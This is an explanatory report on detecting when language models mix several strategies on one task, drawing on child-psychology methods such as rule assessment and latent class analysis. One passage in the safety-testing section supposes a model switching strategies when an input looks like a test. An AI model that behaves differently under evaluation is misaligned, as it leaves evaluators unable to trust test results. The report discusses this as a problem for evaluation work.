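# Detecting when a language model mixes several strategies on one task

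## What does it mean to use several strategies on one task?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It can also do arithmetic, write programs and refuse dangerous requests, although no programmer wrote procedures for these tasks. Developers usually report a model's accuracy, the share of test questions it gets right, but models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A model may follow one procedure on every question, use different procedures on different questions, or add up several partial cues each time. Detecting a mixture means finding out which of these the model is doing, from its answers or from the activity inside the network. Psychologists encountered the same problem earlier in children. *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time* notes that children commonly use a mix of strategies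 even to add single digits.

### Strategies, heuristics and mechanisms

A strategy is a procedure that maps a task's inputs to answers and could be used on many inputs. Retrieving products from memory is a strategy in this sense, but the single stored fact that 7 × 8 is 56 is not. This definition is close to psychological usage. *Processes in arithmetic strategy selection*, a brain-imaging study of adults, describes a strategy as "a procedure or a set of procedures" for reaching a goal. The definition is also close to that of *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026), where a strategy is the broad procedure behind a response, as opposed to its wording or format.

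A heuristic is a strategy, or just a cue, that gives the right answer on only part of the task's inputs. For example, someone who compares lengths by picking the larger number and ignoring the units will be right about 3 metres and 2 metres but wrong about 3 metres and 200 centimetres. Psychologists often define the word differently. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* quotes Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier's definition, "a strategy that ignores part of the information" for the sake of speed and economy, with little loss in accuracy. Checking only the last digit of a whole number fits that definition because it ignores nearly all of the number, but it always shows whether the number is even, so this report counts it as an exact strategy. This report defines heuristics by the inputs they get right because predicting a model's answers depends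 on knowing where its procedure fails.

A mechanism is the internal computation by which a network carries out a strategy or part of one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as learning "neural algorithms", with different parts of the network learning different steps. Researchers can look for heuristics by starting from a network's internals or from the task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from individual units of a network and worked out which numerical patterns each one responds to. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) defines its heuristics from the structure of the task alone, then tests which of them best predicts what models do. Strategies and mechanisms need not correspond one to one, since two different internal computations might carry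 out the same strategy.

### How a language model produces an answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. In Llama3-8B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. For each token, the network keeps a list of numbers, or vector, called the residual stream. The layers run in a fixed order, and each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers per token. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information between token positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of units called neurons, transform the vector at each position. Because layers add their results, many components can contribute to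 the same answer.

After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Each token's probability is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all tokens. A program then samples one token (draws it at random according to these probabilities), appends it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the program always takes the most likely token, and at one it uses the probabilities unchanged, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

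With a network, unlike a child, researchers can also run an interchange intervention, which means replacing part of its internal activity on one input with its activity on another to see how the answer changes. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One hypothesis is that some middle layer holds the sum of the first two numbers in a particular part of the residual stream. To test this, researchers can run the model on 5 + 6 + 1 and save that part, then run it on 2 + 3 + 4 and overwrite the same part, at the same layer, with the saved version. If the hypothesis is right, the answer changes from 9 to 15, because 11 has replaced 5 and the model still adds 4. An answer of 12 would suggest that the part already held the whole sum of the other problem. An answer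 of 9 would suggest that it held nothing the model used later.

### Four things that go by the name of mixture

In the simplest case, a model uses different strategies on different inputs. *RELIC* (2025) gave models a formal grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar can generate the string. On short strings, three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series often worked through the rules. As the strings grew longer, they shifted to invalid arguments about which strings looked likely. A second model classified the written responses, so the finding concerns what the models wrote. The switch may also depend on how much a model knows. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numerical knowledge selectively, when it was more reliable,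 while models with 7 to 8 billion did not make this distinction.

There is also evidence of such switching at the level of mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of the same task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each version they found a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces the model's behaviour when they disable the rest. They tried each circuit on the other versions. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. A one-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other. The strongest evidence of switching is therefore the small number of pairs that transferred in neither direction.

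A model can also switch between repeated samples of one input, proving a theorem by induction on one run and by contradiction on the next. Altabaa and Lafferty describe this with a hidden variable *z*, the strategy. For a finite list of strategies their formula reads

p(y | x) = Σ_z r(z | x) · g(y | x, z).

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the response, *r* is the probability of choosing each strategy on that question, and *g* is the probability of the response given the strategy. Switching between inputs is the special case in which *r* is 1 for a single strategy on each question, and the strategy chosen differs between questions. A model with one strategy can also slip, meaning that it departs from the strategy through random error, so varying answers alone do not show switching.

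In a blend, several cues or mechanisms contribute to the same answer inside one computation. When Llama3-8B completes "226 − 68 =", one neuron is strongly active because the result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found that each slightly raises the logit of 158, though none would single out the answer on its own.

Blending two mechanisms can give different results from switching rapidly between them. Suppose one mechanism gives logits of 4, 0 and 3 to the answers A, B and C, and another gives 0, 4 and 3. A model that picks one mechanism at random on each run answers C about 27% of the time, and A or B otherwise. A model that adds the logits gets 4, 4 and 6, so it answers C about 79% of the time, even though neither mechanism ranks C first.

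Finally, people speak of a mixture when a model's strategy changes over training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with simple heuristics, including the frequencies of word sequences of various lengths. The correlations rose and fell differently for different lengths as training went on. A model that used one strategy in its first week of training and another in its last may have mixed them in between, but it need not have used both at any single moment. Pooling snapshots from different stages cannot show whether it did.

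### Two models that score 80%

Two models can both score 80% on the same test when only one of them uses several strategies. Model 1 uses an exact algorithm on every question but makes mistakes on 20% of them. Model 2 uses the exact algorithm, without mistakes, on half the questions and a heuristic that is right 60% of the time on the other half. Its score is half of 100% plus half of 60%, which is also 80%.

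On a new test where the heuristic always fails, Model 1 would again score 80%. Model 2 would score 50% if it divided the questions between its strategies as before, and zero if every question triggered the heuristic.

A model's score on one test only loosely constrains its score on a second test where its heuristic always fails. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the model uses the exact algorithm and *h* the accuracy of its heuristic on the rest. Its score on the first test is p + (1 − p)h. A score of 80% fits p = 0.5 and h = 0.6, but it also fits p = 0.2 and h = 0.75, or p = 0.75 and h = 0.2. The score on the second test is just *p*, which is 50%, 20% or 75% in these three cases. Even an evaluator who knew that the model mixes exactly these two strategies could conclude from the first score only that the second will lie between 0 and 80%. Diagnostic items, which are questions on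 which the candidate strategies give different answers, would help.

Slips and failed heuristics also produce different results when each question is asked in twenty different wordings. If Model 1 slips independently each time, it gets only about 1% of the questions right in all twenty. If the wording affects neither Model 2's choice of strategy nor the answers its heuristic gives, it gets the same 80% right every time. Real models show a milder form of this contrast. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared four models whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed by at most 2.8 points. The share of questions they answered reliably across reformulations differed by up to 11.1 points.

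The 80% test result is still a good forecast for either model on further questions drawn at random from the same pool, because the same strategies will appear in the same proportions. When the inputs change, the result supports a prediction only if the model uses the same strategy on the new inputs and that strategy works as well there as it did on the test.

Researchers have found many models that score about the same on a test but behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first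 does not imply the second. On these, the copies scored between 0% and 66.2%. A copy that only checked whether the two sentences share the same words would get every such pair wrong. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported that models with equally good test results also behaved very differently in use in medical imaging, computer vision and other fields.

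Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found that pairs of newer models with accuracy above 60% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, still gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. The prompts were fixed and there was no random sampling, so chance does not explain the disagreement. It could come from different strategies, or from differences in factual knowledge between models that use the same strategy.

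The problem is more serious for safety tests, where the untested inputs are usually the ones that matter. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful prompts on one benchmark and Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.16%. Both look safe by that measure, but Llama also refused 11.12% of harmless prompts, against 0.80% for Qwen, including a request for help with a website for debate and free speech. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models like Llama react to surface signs of risk and not to the intent of the request. If they are right, Llama's good safety score comes partly from a heuristic that we would expect to fail on harmful requests phrased in innocent words. However, they base this explanation on reading examples and did not test the mechanism.

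*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) reports a case with almost the same numbers as the invented one. Eleven tasks pair an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene, such as a *Salmonella* culture among the items to put in a fridge meant for reagents. When the tasks were chat questions about an imagined robot, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose the dangerous action in 2% of episodes, which made it as safe as the GPT models in the study. When it controlled a simulated robot arm, it did so in 80% of episodes, while the GPT models stayed at or below 10%. The input always included the information that revealed the danger. DeepSeek's chat result did not predict its behavior with the robot arm, but these rates do not show whether it switched strategies or used a single strategy that responded to the change of format. Failure to notice the danger can explain at most some of the unsafe actions, since across the six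 models tested, 73% of unsafe episodes contained a warning about the hazard before the action.

A model might even switch strategies depending on whether the input looks like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognises an evaluation and acts on it, the results could stop being a guide to its behaviour in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, address this with a method that doesn't require knowing the model's strategy. They take real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and have the new model write the next reply, so that the test inputs have nearly the same distribution as future ones. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour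 was too low by a factor of 21. The method works well for common situations. When a situation hardly occurs in past conversations, there are too few examples to test on, and a forecast has to rest on some idea of what the model is doing.

### One algorithm or several?

One could object that Model 2 uses only one strategy, since a programmer could write it as a single program that runs the exact algorithm on questions of a certain type and the heuristic on all others. Pîslar and colleagues do something similar. They join several causal models, which are diagrams of variables and rules that describe how a network might compute its answer, into one larger causal model that activates different variables for different inputs.

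The objection has no general answer, because no general rule determines when two programs are the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue this using Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The modern version divides and keeps the remainder, so 21 and 6 become 6 and 3, and since 3 divides 6, the answer is 3. Euclid's own version repeatedly subtracts the smaller number, going from 21 to 15, 9 and 3. Most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm, yet the subtraction version is slower, and a child who cannot divide could carry it out. The difference disappears on a simple machine that divides by repeated subtraction. Blass and colleagues also construct a chain of 63 programs in which each looks like a trivial variant of its neighbour, while the first and last look like different algorithms. They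 conclude that whether two algorithms are the same depends on the purpose of the person asking.

Whether a model uses one strategy or several also depends on the level of description. If we compare only inputs and outputs, a program that finds the number 181 by a long search is equivalent to one that simply returns 181. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, call this the weakest form of equivalence. A more detailed description separates the two programs, while a more abstract one can group mechanisms that look different. For example, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks with divergent circuits for clock-style addition share one algorithm at a more abstract level. The levels are also harder to keep apart in neural networks because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025)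 points out, these networks blur the line between an algorithm and its physical implementation.

Model 2's score of 50% on the new test doesn't depend on whether we describe the model as using one branching algorithm or two strategies. Both descriptions lead to the same forecast, provided they include which questions take which branch. The number of strategies is a matter of convention, so we only need a fixed rule for counting them.

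To count strategies, we start from a stated list of candidates for the task. Two candidates count as different if, on some possible question, they would give different answers or, where the answers agree, differ in their typical errors, time taken or written steps. A model switches strategies if no single candidate accounts for its behaviour on the inputs under study, apart from slips. By this rule, Model 2 has two strategies. Ordinary column addition has one, even though it contains a branch (carry if the column comes to more than nine), because the same candidate covers sums with and without carrying. We use "switching mixture" for switching between inputs or between samples, and "blend" for joint contributions to one answer. The parts of a blend count as separate if an intervention could change one part's contribution and leave the others in place. Someone who starts from a different list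 may count a different number of strategies, and in some cases even unlimited data would not decide between the two lists.

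## How did psychologists discover that children mix strategies?

In 1976 the developmental psychologist Robert Siegler listed strategies that children might use on a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget had devised to study children's reasoning. The child looks at a beam resting on a central support, the fulcrum, with pegs at equal intervals along both arms. An experimenter holds the beam still with a pin and puts some weights on one peg on each side. The child then predicts whether the beam will tip left, tip right, or balance once the pin comes out. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the fulcrum. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down.

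Siegler proposed that children solve these problems by one of four rules:

- Rule I: compare the number of weights and ignore distance.
- Rule II: compare the number of weights, and look at distance only if the numbers are equal.
- Rule III: always consider both, but "muddle through" if one side has more weights and the other has its weights further out.
- Rule IV: compare the torques.

All four are strategies in this report's sense, and the first three are heuristics. *Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) recounts that Siegler found the rules by interviewing children, then designed problems that would identify a child's rule without an interview. *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) describes a version of the test with 24 problems, four of each of six types, in which the child gets no feedback. The examples in this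 table are invented, and the heavier side is always on the left in the conflict problems.

| Problem type | Left side / right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 weights on peg 2 / 3 on peg 2 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
| Weight | 4 on peg 2 / 2 on peg 2 | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 3 on peg 4 / 3 on peg 2 | balance | left | left | left |
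| Conflict-weight | 5 on peg 2 / 2 on peg 4 | left | left | guess | left |
| Conflict-distance | 3 on peg 2 / 2 on peg 4 | left | left | guess | right |
| Conflict-balance | 4 on peg 2 / 2 on peg 4 | left | left | guess | balance |
| Expected score out of 24 | | 12 | 16 | 16 | 24 |

Rules II and III have the same expected score, but their errors differ. On conflict problems, a child using Rule II always chooses the heavier side, and so gets all four conflict-weight problems right and the other eight wrong. A child using Rule III gets about a third of each conflict type right, with errors in no particular direction. On conflict-weight problems this child does worse than a child using Rule I, who knows less about the task.

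Wrong answers also help identify which rule a child is using. On a distance problem, a child could wrongly choose "balance" or the side with the weights closer in, but Rule I predicts "balance". Four "balance" answers on distance problems, together with correct answers on the weight and conflict-weight problems, point clearly to Rule I.

### How many mismatches are too many?

In Siegler's procedure, called rule assessment, the researcher works out the answers each rule predicts, compares them with the child's answers and assigns the child to the rule that matches best, if the match is good enough. Rule III predicts no particular answer on conflict problems, so researchers treated "muddle through" as random guessing among the three options. According to McClelland and Jenkins, a child with fewer than four mismatches counted as using the rule, and about 90% of the children fitted one of the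 four rules. Children up to about 6 or 7 typically ignored distance, while college students typically used Rule III or IV.

Chance cannot explain such a high share. A child who guessed on every problem would have less than a one in ten million chance of matching at least 21 of the 24 answers that Rule I predicts. The same holds for Rules II and IV. The children's answers were therefore highly regular, but this doesn't determine where to put the cut-off.

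The right cut-off depends on how often children slip, which rule assessment does not estimate. If a child always follows Rule I but slips on 5% of problems, independently each time, the chance of four or more mismatches is about 3%. It rises to about 21% if the child slips on 10% of problems, and to about 74% at 20%. A cut-off that suits careful children would therefore reject most careless ones who use the same rule. Jansen and colleagues note that perfect consistency is rare and that it is hard to define, without being arbitrary, how much consistency is enough. *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997) makes the same criticism and replaces the fixed cut-off with a statistical test of how many rules the data require.

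A generous cut-off can also hide a switching mixture. Rules I and II differ only on the four distance problems. If a child follows Rule II on two of these and Rule I on the other two, the child's answers will have two mismatches with each rule, and the child will fit both rules by mismatch count alone. Recording either rule would misreport a mixture as a single strategy with a few slips.

Later studies found children who alternated between rules. Jansen and colleagues report that when researchers analysed separate parts of the same test, Rule I was stable, but children sometimes alternated between Rules II and III. Some also alternated between Rule III and an addition rule not on Siegler's list. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) point out that several studies, including Siegler's own 1981 study, contain patterns of answers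 that no single rule fully fits.

Rule assessment can also mistake the addition rule for an understanding of torque. A child who uses the addition rule adds weight and distance on each side and picks the side with the larger sum. This gives the right answer for every example in the table, so on a test made up of such problems, the researcher would credit the child with understanding torque. But if five weights sit on peg 1 on the left and two on peg 3 on the right, the sums are 6 and 5, so the addition rule predicts that the left side will go down. The torques are 5 and 6, so the right side does. In *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*, Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) therefore separate the conflict problems that addition solves from those that it doesn't. They warn that anyone who fixes the list of rules in advance may overlook others.

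Better problems still can't distinguish every pair of strategies. A child using what psychologists call the buggy rule imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time and removing one weight at each step, until the two sides have equal weights or equal distances. Each step subtracts one from the weight and adds one to the distance, so the sum of the two stays the same. The buggy rule therefore gives the same answer as the addition rule on every problem, and researchers need other evidence, such as solution times, to tell them apart.

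The answer options can hide strategies too. Filion and Sirois (2021), in *Children's (Mis)understanding of the Balance Beam (Online Edition)*, asked 40 children what each arm of the beam would do, instead of offering the usual three outcomes. Nine of the twenty 4- and 5-year-olds, but none of the 9- and 10-year-olds, predicted something impossible for a rigid beam, most often that both arms would go down. The standard test would have forced those nine children to choose a possible movement, and their answers might have looked like guessing or like one of the rules.

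### The average that fitted a strategy most trials did not use

Rule assessment assigns each child one rule. Siegler's 1987 study of addition showed how much researchers can miss when they assume that a child uses only one strategy.

At the time, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. For 3 + 6 a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". They called this the min strategy, because the number of counting steps equals the smaller, or minimum, number. If every step takes about the same time, solution times should lie on a straight line:

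T = a + b · m,

where *m* is the smaller number, *b* is the time per step and *a* is the time for everything else. The prediction had held in Europe and North America, in standard and special education, and for individual children as well as groups.

In *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988), Siegler reports timing children on simple addition problems and asking them how they had solved each one. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose linearly with the smaller number, and from these data alone he would have drawn the usual conclusion. But the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five strategies in all, and most described at least three. The most common were the min strategy, counting from one, and retrieval (recalling the answer from memory).

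Siegler then sorted the solution times by the strategy the child had reported. When children reported the min strategy, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in the pooled data or in earlier studies. When they reported any other strategy, it explained less than 40%.

An average can mislead in this way even if a child never uses the min strategy. Suppose a girl either recalls the answer, which takes her 2 seconds, or counts from one, which takes her 6. She recalls 90% of the answers when the smaller number is 1, 70% when it is 2, 50% when it is 3 and 30% when it is 4. Her average times are then 2.4, 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8 seconds, a straight line that rises by 0.8 seconds for each unit of the smaller number. A researcher would conclude that she counts up from the larger number at 0.8 seconds per step. But her average rises because she counts from one more often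 as the smaller number grows, not because either strategy gets slower.

The example exaggerates, because real counting times depend on the numbers and some of the trials in Siegler's study did follow the min strategy. But it shows why the model's fit to individual children wasn't evidence that each child used only one strategy, since a single child's average can mix times from several.

Pooling can also hide a pattern that holds within every strategy. According to the power law of practice, the time *T* that a task takes falls with the number of attempts *N* as T = B · N^(−α), where *B* and α are constants. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, had people practise arithmetic-like tasks until they moved from step-by-step calculation to memory. The law failed in the overall data but held within each strategy. Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*,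 likewise concluded that the law applies to each strategy within a task. A bad fit to pooled data is therefore weak evidence against the law being tested. A good fit is also weak evidence that people used a single strategy.

### When to believe a child's report

Siegler needed a way to check the children's reports, because a young child may not know how she found an answer, or may give the explanation she thinks an adult wants. The timing data provided a test because the reports did not determine the times. If the children had picked strategy names at random, the min model would have fitted the trials labelled "min" about as well as the others. A child who said "I counted" whenever an answer took a long time would have labelled trials better than chance, but that alone would not make the times on those trials follow the size of the smaller number so closely.

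The agreement supports the reports as a whole, but individual reports can still be wrong. Siegler found some incorrect reports in a study with his graduate student Eric Jenkins. They selected 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the min strategy and gave them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. They recorded each child on video and asked after every problem how the child had solved it. This design, in which researchers closely observe the same children while their thinking changes, is called microgenetic.

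Seven of the nine children discovered the min strategy, some in the first five sessions and others only after the 25th. Some noticed that they had found a new and more efficient method. Others said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger number, so for these trials the recording was better evidence than the child's explanation. Jansen and colleagues cite later work in which response times revealed a new strategy before interviews did. Researchers similarly need to check a language model's account of its own method against independent evidence.

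Siegler and Jenkins also changed the problems to make the choice of strategy matter more. Counting from one takes many steps on 24 + 3 or 2 + 23, but the min strategy takes only two or three. Within two sessions of the introduction of such problems, use of the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted, and the gain lasted after they returned to ordinary problems such as 7 + 4. So the mix of strategies a researcher finds depends partly on the test problems, and working through them can change the mix.

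### How a child might choose

If children have several strategies, something must determine which one they use on a given problem. In 1984 Siegler and the computer scientist Jeff Shrager proposed a simpler mechanism than judging each problem's difficulty and then selecting a method, and they wrote a program that simulated it. Siegler's 1988 paper describes a more general version with three strategies: retrieval, the min strategy and counting from one.

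The program stores two kinds of knowledge. Each strategy has a strength, based on how fast and accurate it has been, both on the particular problem and on all problems so far. Each problem also has associations with possible answers, some of them wrong. For 2 + 1 nearly all the associative strength lies on 3, while for 3 + 5 it is spread over several answers. The program then works as follows:

1. It picks a strategy at random, with a probability equal to that strategy's strength divided by the total strength of all the strategies.
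2. If it has picked a counting strategy, it counts and states the result.
3. If it has picked retrieval, it draws an answer with a probability proportional to the answer's association with the problem. In Siegler's example, it draws 3 for the problem 2 + 1 in 80% of cases.
4. If the association for that answer exceeds a threshold called the confidence criterion, it states the answer. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

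These steps make retrieval more common on easy problems without any judgement of difficulty. Let *q* be the probability of picking retrieval in step 1 and *c* the probability that the retrieved answer passes the criterion. Since the program starts again after each failure, the share of problems on which it ends up stating a retrieved answer is

qc / (1 − q + qc).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.8, which might be true for 2 + 1, the share is 44%. If c falls to 0.1, as it might for 3 + 5, the share falls to 9%, even though the program picks retrieval just as often in step 1.

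After each problem, the program strengthens the association between the problem and the stated answer and updates its record of the strategy's speed and accuracy, so it learns which strategy suits which problem. On 9 + 1, the min strategy takes one count, while counting from one takes ten. On 5 + 5, the min strategy takes five counts instead of ten, but young children find each count harder when they start from a number other than one. When the program includes this difficulty, it learns to prefer the min strategy on 9 + 1 and, for a while, counting from one on 5 + 5. Kindergarteners and first graders show the same difference.

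When the program counts accurately, it also strengthens the correct association, so retrieval passes the criterion more often and replaces counting. When it miscounts, it strengthens wrong answers that it may later retrieve. Siegler reports a similar pattern in multiplication. Children who work out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add one too few or one too many and get 28 or 36. The same types of error are the most common when children recall answers from memory, and adults make them under time pressure.

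The simulation reproduced children's strategy choices, relative difficulties and errors well enough to show that such a simple mechanism could produce them. That does not prove that children use it, since another mechanism might produce the same patterns. The program also did not explain where new strategies come from, which Siegler called its most conspicuous gap. It could not invent a strategy, but it could give a new one temporary extra strength, called novelty points, so that it would try the strategy before building up a record of success.

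### Overlapping waves

Siegler's later work describes development as a series of overlapping waves. At any age a child has several strategies, each with its own probability of use, and these probabilities rise and fall as the child gains experience. The older view was roughly that children use one strategy at each age, then move up quickly to the next.

Group averages can't show which of these pictures is right. If a hundred children each switched abruptly from counting to retrieval, but at different ages, the average use of counting would still decline smoothly. Individual children provide better evidence, such as those in the addition study who reported three or more strategies within a single period. Microgenetic studies add evidence about change over time. *Learning in Waves*, an article in Science News, reports Siegler's summary of about 50 such studies from one decade. In those studies,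 children usually learned gradually, and they often went back to an older strategy for a while after finding a more effective one.

Shrager has since rebuilt the 1984 program as a neural network with some features of a language model. Rahman and Shrager (2025), in *A Small Math Model*, represent each number as a learned vector and use a simplified form of attention to weight the numbers in each problem. The network handles only the numbers 1 to 5 and two operations, counting up and adding. It can recall a sum directly or use simulated finger-counting, which relies on the counting it has learned. It chooses between them using the entropy of its output probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread, whereas the 1984 program applied a criterion to single answers. When the probabilities are spread too widely, the network uses finger-counting and then trains on the result.

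The network reproduced the main wave of the original theory. Finger-counting became more common while addition was improving fastest, then gradually fell to zero as recall replaced it. Early in training, the network's answers to 3 + 4 included 3 and 4, which repeat a number from the problem, and 5, which comes next in the counting sequence. By the end, it gave 7 with a probability close to 1. Counting practice usually helped the network learn addition, but when addition began too early, its weak counting skills hindered it at first.

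Rahman and Shrager compared these curves with the theory's predictions but did not fit them to records of individual children. They also built both strategies and the threshold between them into the system, so the network had to learn when recall was reliable but did not have to develop a second strategy or a way of switching to it. They left discovering new strategies and choosing adaptively among a wider range of them to future work, although the 1988 simulation had already handled adaptive choice among three.

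## How can statistics count the strategies behind a set of answers?

In rule assessment, the researcher decides in advance which rules exist and how many mismatches to allow. A statistical model can estimate both from the answers if it treats each respondent's strategy as a hidden variable and assigns a probability to slips. According to Jansen and colleagues, Rindskopf suggested latent class analysis for this purpose in 1987. Ten years later, Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas applied it to the balance scale in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*.

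### The latent class model

Latent class analysis starts from the idea that respondents belong to a few groups, called classes, which nobody can observe directly. Let π_c be the share of respondents in class *c*, and let P(r_i | c) be the probability that a member of that class gives answer r_i to item *i*. The probability that a randomly chosen respondent gives a whole set of answers **r** is then

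P(**r**) = Σ_c π_c · Π_i P(r_i | c),

where Π_i stands for the product over all items. Multiplying the probabilities is only legitimate if, within a class, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. The classes must therefore account for every connection between items, and those connections are what allow a researcher to find the classes.

Suppose half of a group of children use Rule I on the balance scale and half use Rule II. Every child departs from their rule on 10% of problems, choosing each of the two other answers 5% of the time. On a distance problem, Rule II gives the right answer and Rule I gives "balance", so Rule II children are right 90% of the time, Rule I children 5% and the whole group 47.5%. If the answers to different problems were unrelated, about 23% of the children would get two distance problems right. In this group 41% do, because a child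 who gets one right probably uses Rule II. Among the Rule II children alone, those who get one problem right are no more likely than the others to get the second right.

To fit the model, a computer looks for the class sizes and answer probabilities that make the observed data most probable. The quantity it maximises, the likelihood, is P(**r**) multiplied over all respondents. The usual procedure goes back and forth between classes and respondents:

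1. Start with arbitrary class sizes and answer probabilities.
2. For each respondent, calculate the probability of belonging to each class, which is π_c · Π_i P(r_i | c) divided by P(**r**).
3. Recalculate each class's size and answer probabilities from all respondents, counting each one in proportion to the probability of membership.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

The procedure can stop at a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall, so Hofman and colleagues ran it from twenty random starting points.

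The probabilities in step 2, called posterior probabilities, replace the cut-off of rule assessment. In the invented group, a correct answer to a distance problem is 18 times as probable under Rule II as under Rule I (90% versus 5%), and "balance" is 18 times as probable under Rule I as under Rule II. If a child gives three correct answers and one "balance", the "balance" cancels one correct answer, and the other two make the child 18 × 18 = 324 times as likely to be using Rule II as Rule I. A child with two of each has a posterior probability of 50% for each rule.

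The model assumes that each child uses exactly one rule, so that 50% reflects uncertainty about which one, not the share of problems on which the child uses each rule. A child who alternates between the rules gets the same number as a Rule II child who slipped twice. If many children answered this way, a model with more classes could give them their own class, in which "balance" and the correct answer are about equally common. The researcher would still have to decide whether these children alternate between two rules or guess between two answers.

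### Choosing the number of classes

Adding a class never makes the best achievable fit worse, so fit alone would favour as many classes as there are different sets of answers. Researchers therefore subtract something for complexity. The most common way is the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L),

where *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, *n* is the number of respondents and *L* is the likelihood. The model with the lowest BIC wins.

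The number *k* grows fast. With nine classes and 16 items with three possible answers each, there are 8 free class sizes (the ninth follows from the rest) and 9 × 16 × 2 = 288 free answer probabilities, so *k* is 296. Hofman and colleagues reduced this to 152 by tying together the items of each type, while letting the probabilities vary with the size of the difference between the two sides. Each further class then added 17 quantities, which, with 779 children, raises the penalty by 17 × ln(779), or about 113 points.

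Their BIC fell from 12,336 with eight classes to 12,315 with nine, then rose to 12,373 with ten. The tenth class improved the fit, but by only about half as much as needed to offset its penalty. The 21-point drop from eight classes to nine is small relative to the total, but it corresponds to odds of roughly 36,000 to 1 in favor of nine. These odds compare only the models the researchers tried, all of which could be wrong.

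The number of classes that BIC selects also depends on how much data there is. A group that makes up 2% of 779 children has about 16 members, and each would have to add about 3.6 to the log-likelihood to justify a separate class for the group. With ten times as many children, the group would have 156 members but the penalty would rise by only a third, so 0.5 from each member would be enough. BIC therefore gives the number of classes that a particular dataset can support, and this count will leave out rare strategies.

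The number of classes can depend even on how an analysis measures a model's complexity. Jansen and van der Maas found four classes in the answers to distance problems, and Hofman and colleagues later found three in the same answers. The earlier analysis estimated some probabilities as exactly zero and left them out of its measure of complexity. The later one expressed probabilities in a form that cannot reach zero, so it counted all of them.

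### Which rules did 805 children use?

The data for these comparisons came from *The Development of Children's Rule Use on the Balance Scale Task* (2002), for which Jansen and van der Maas gave a paper-and-pencil test to 805 participants aged 5 to 19. (A repository copy of the abstract has 905, apparently by mistake, since Hofman and colleagues also report 805.) The test had five weight problems, five distance problems and five of each of three types of conflict problem. The addition rule solves two of the conflict types but not the third.

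Hofman and colleagues dropped 26 participants who had not understood the task or had left answers out, and analysed the other 779. Six of their nine classes matched a recognisable rule. The last column of the table gives the average posterior probability that children assigned to a class belong to it. This probability would be about 0.11 if the answers contained no information about class.

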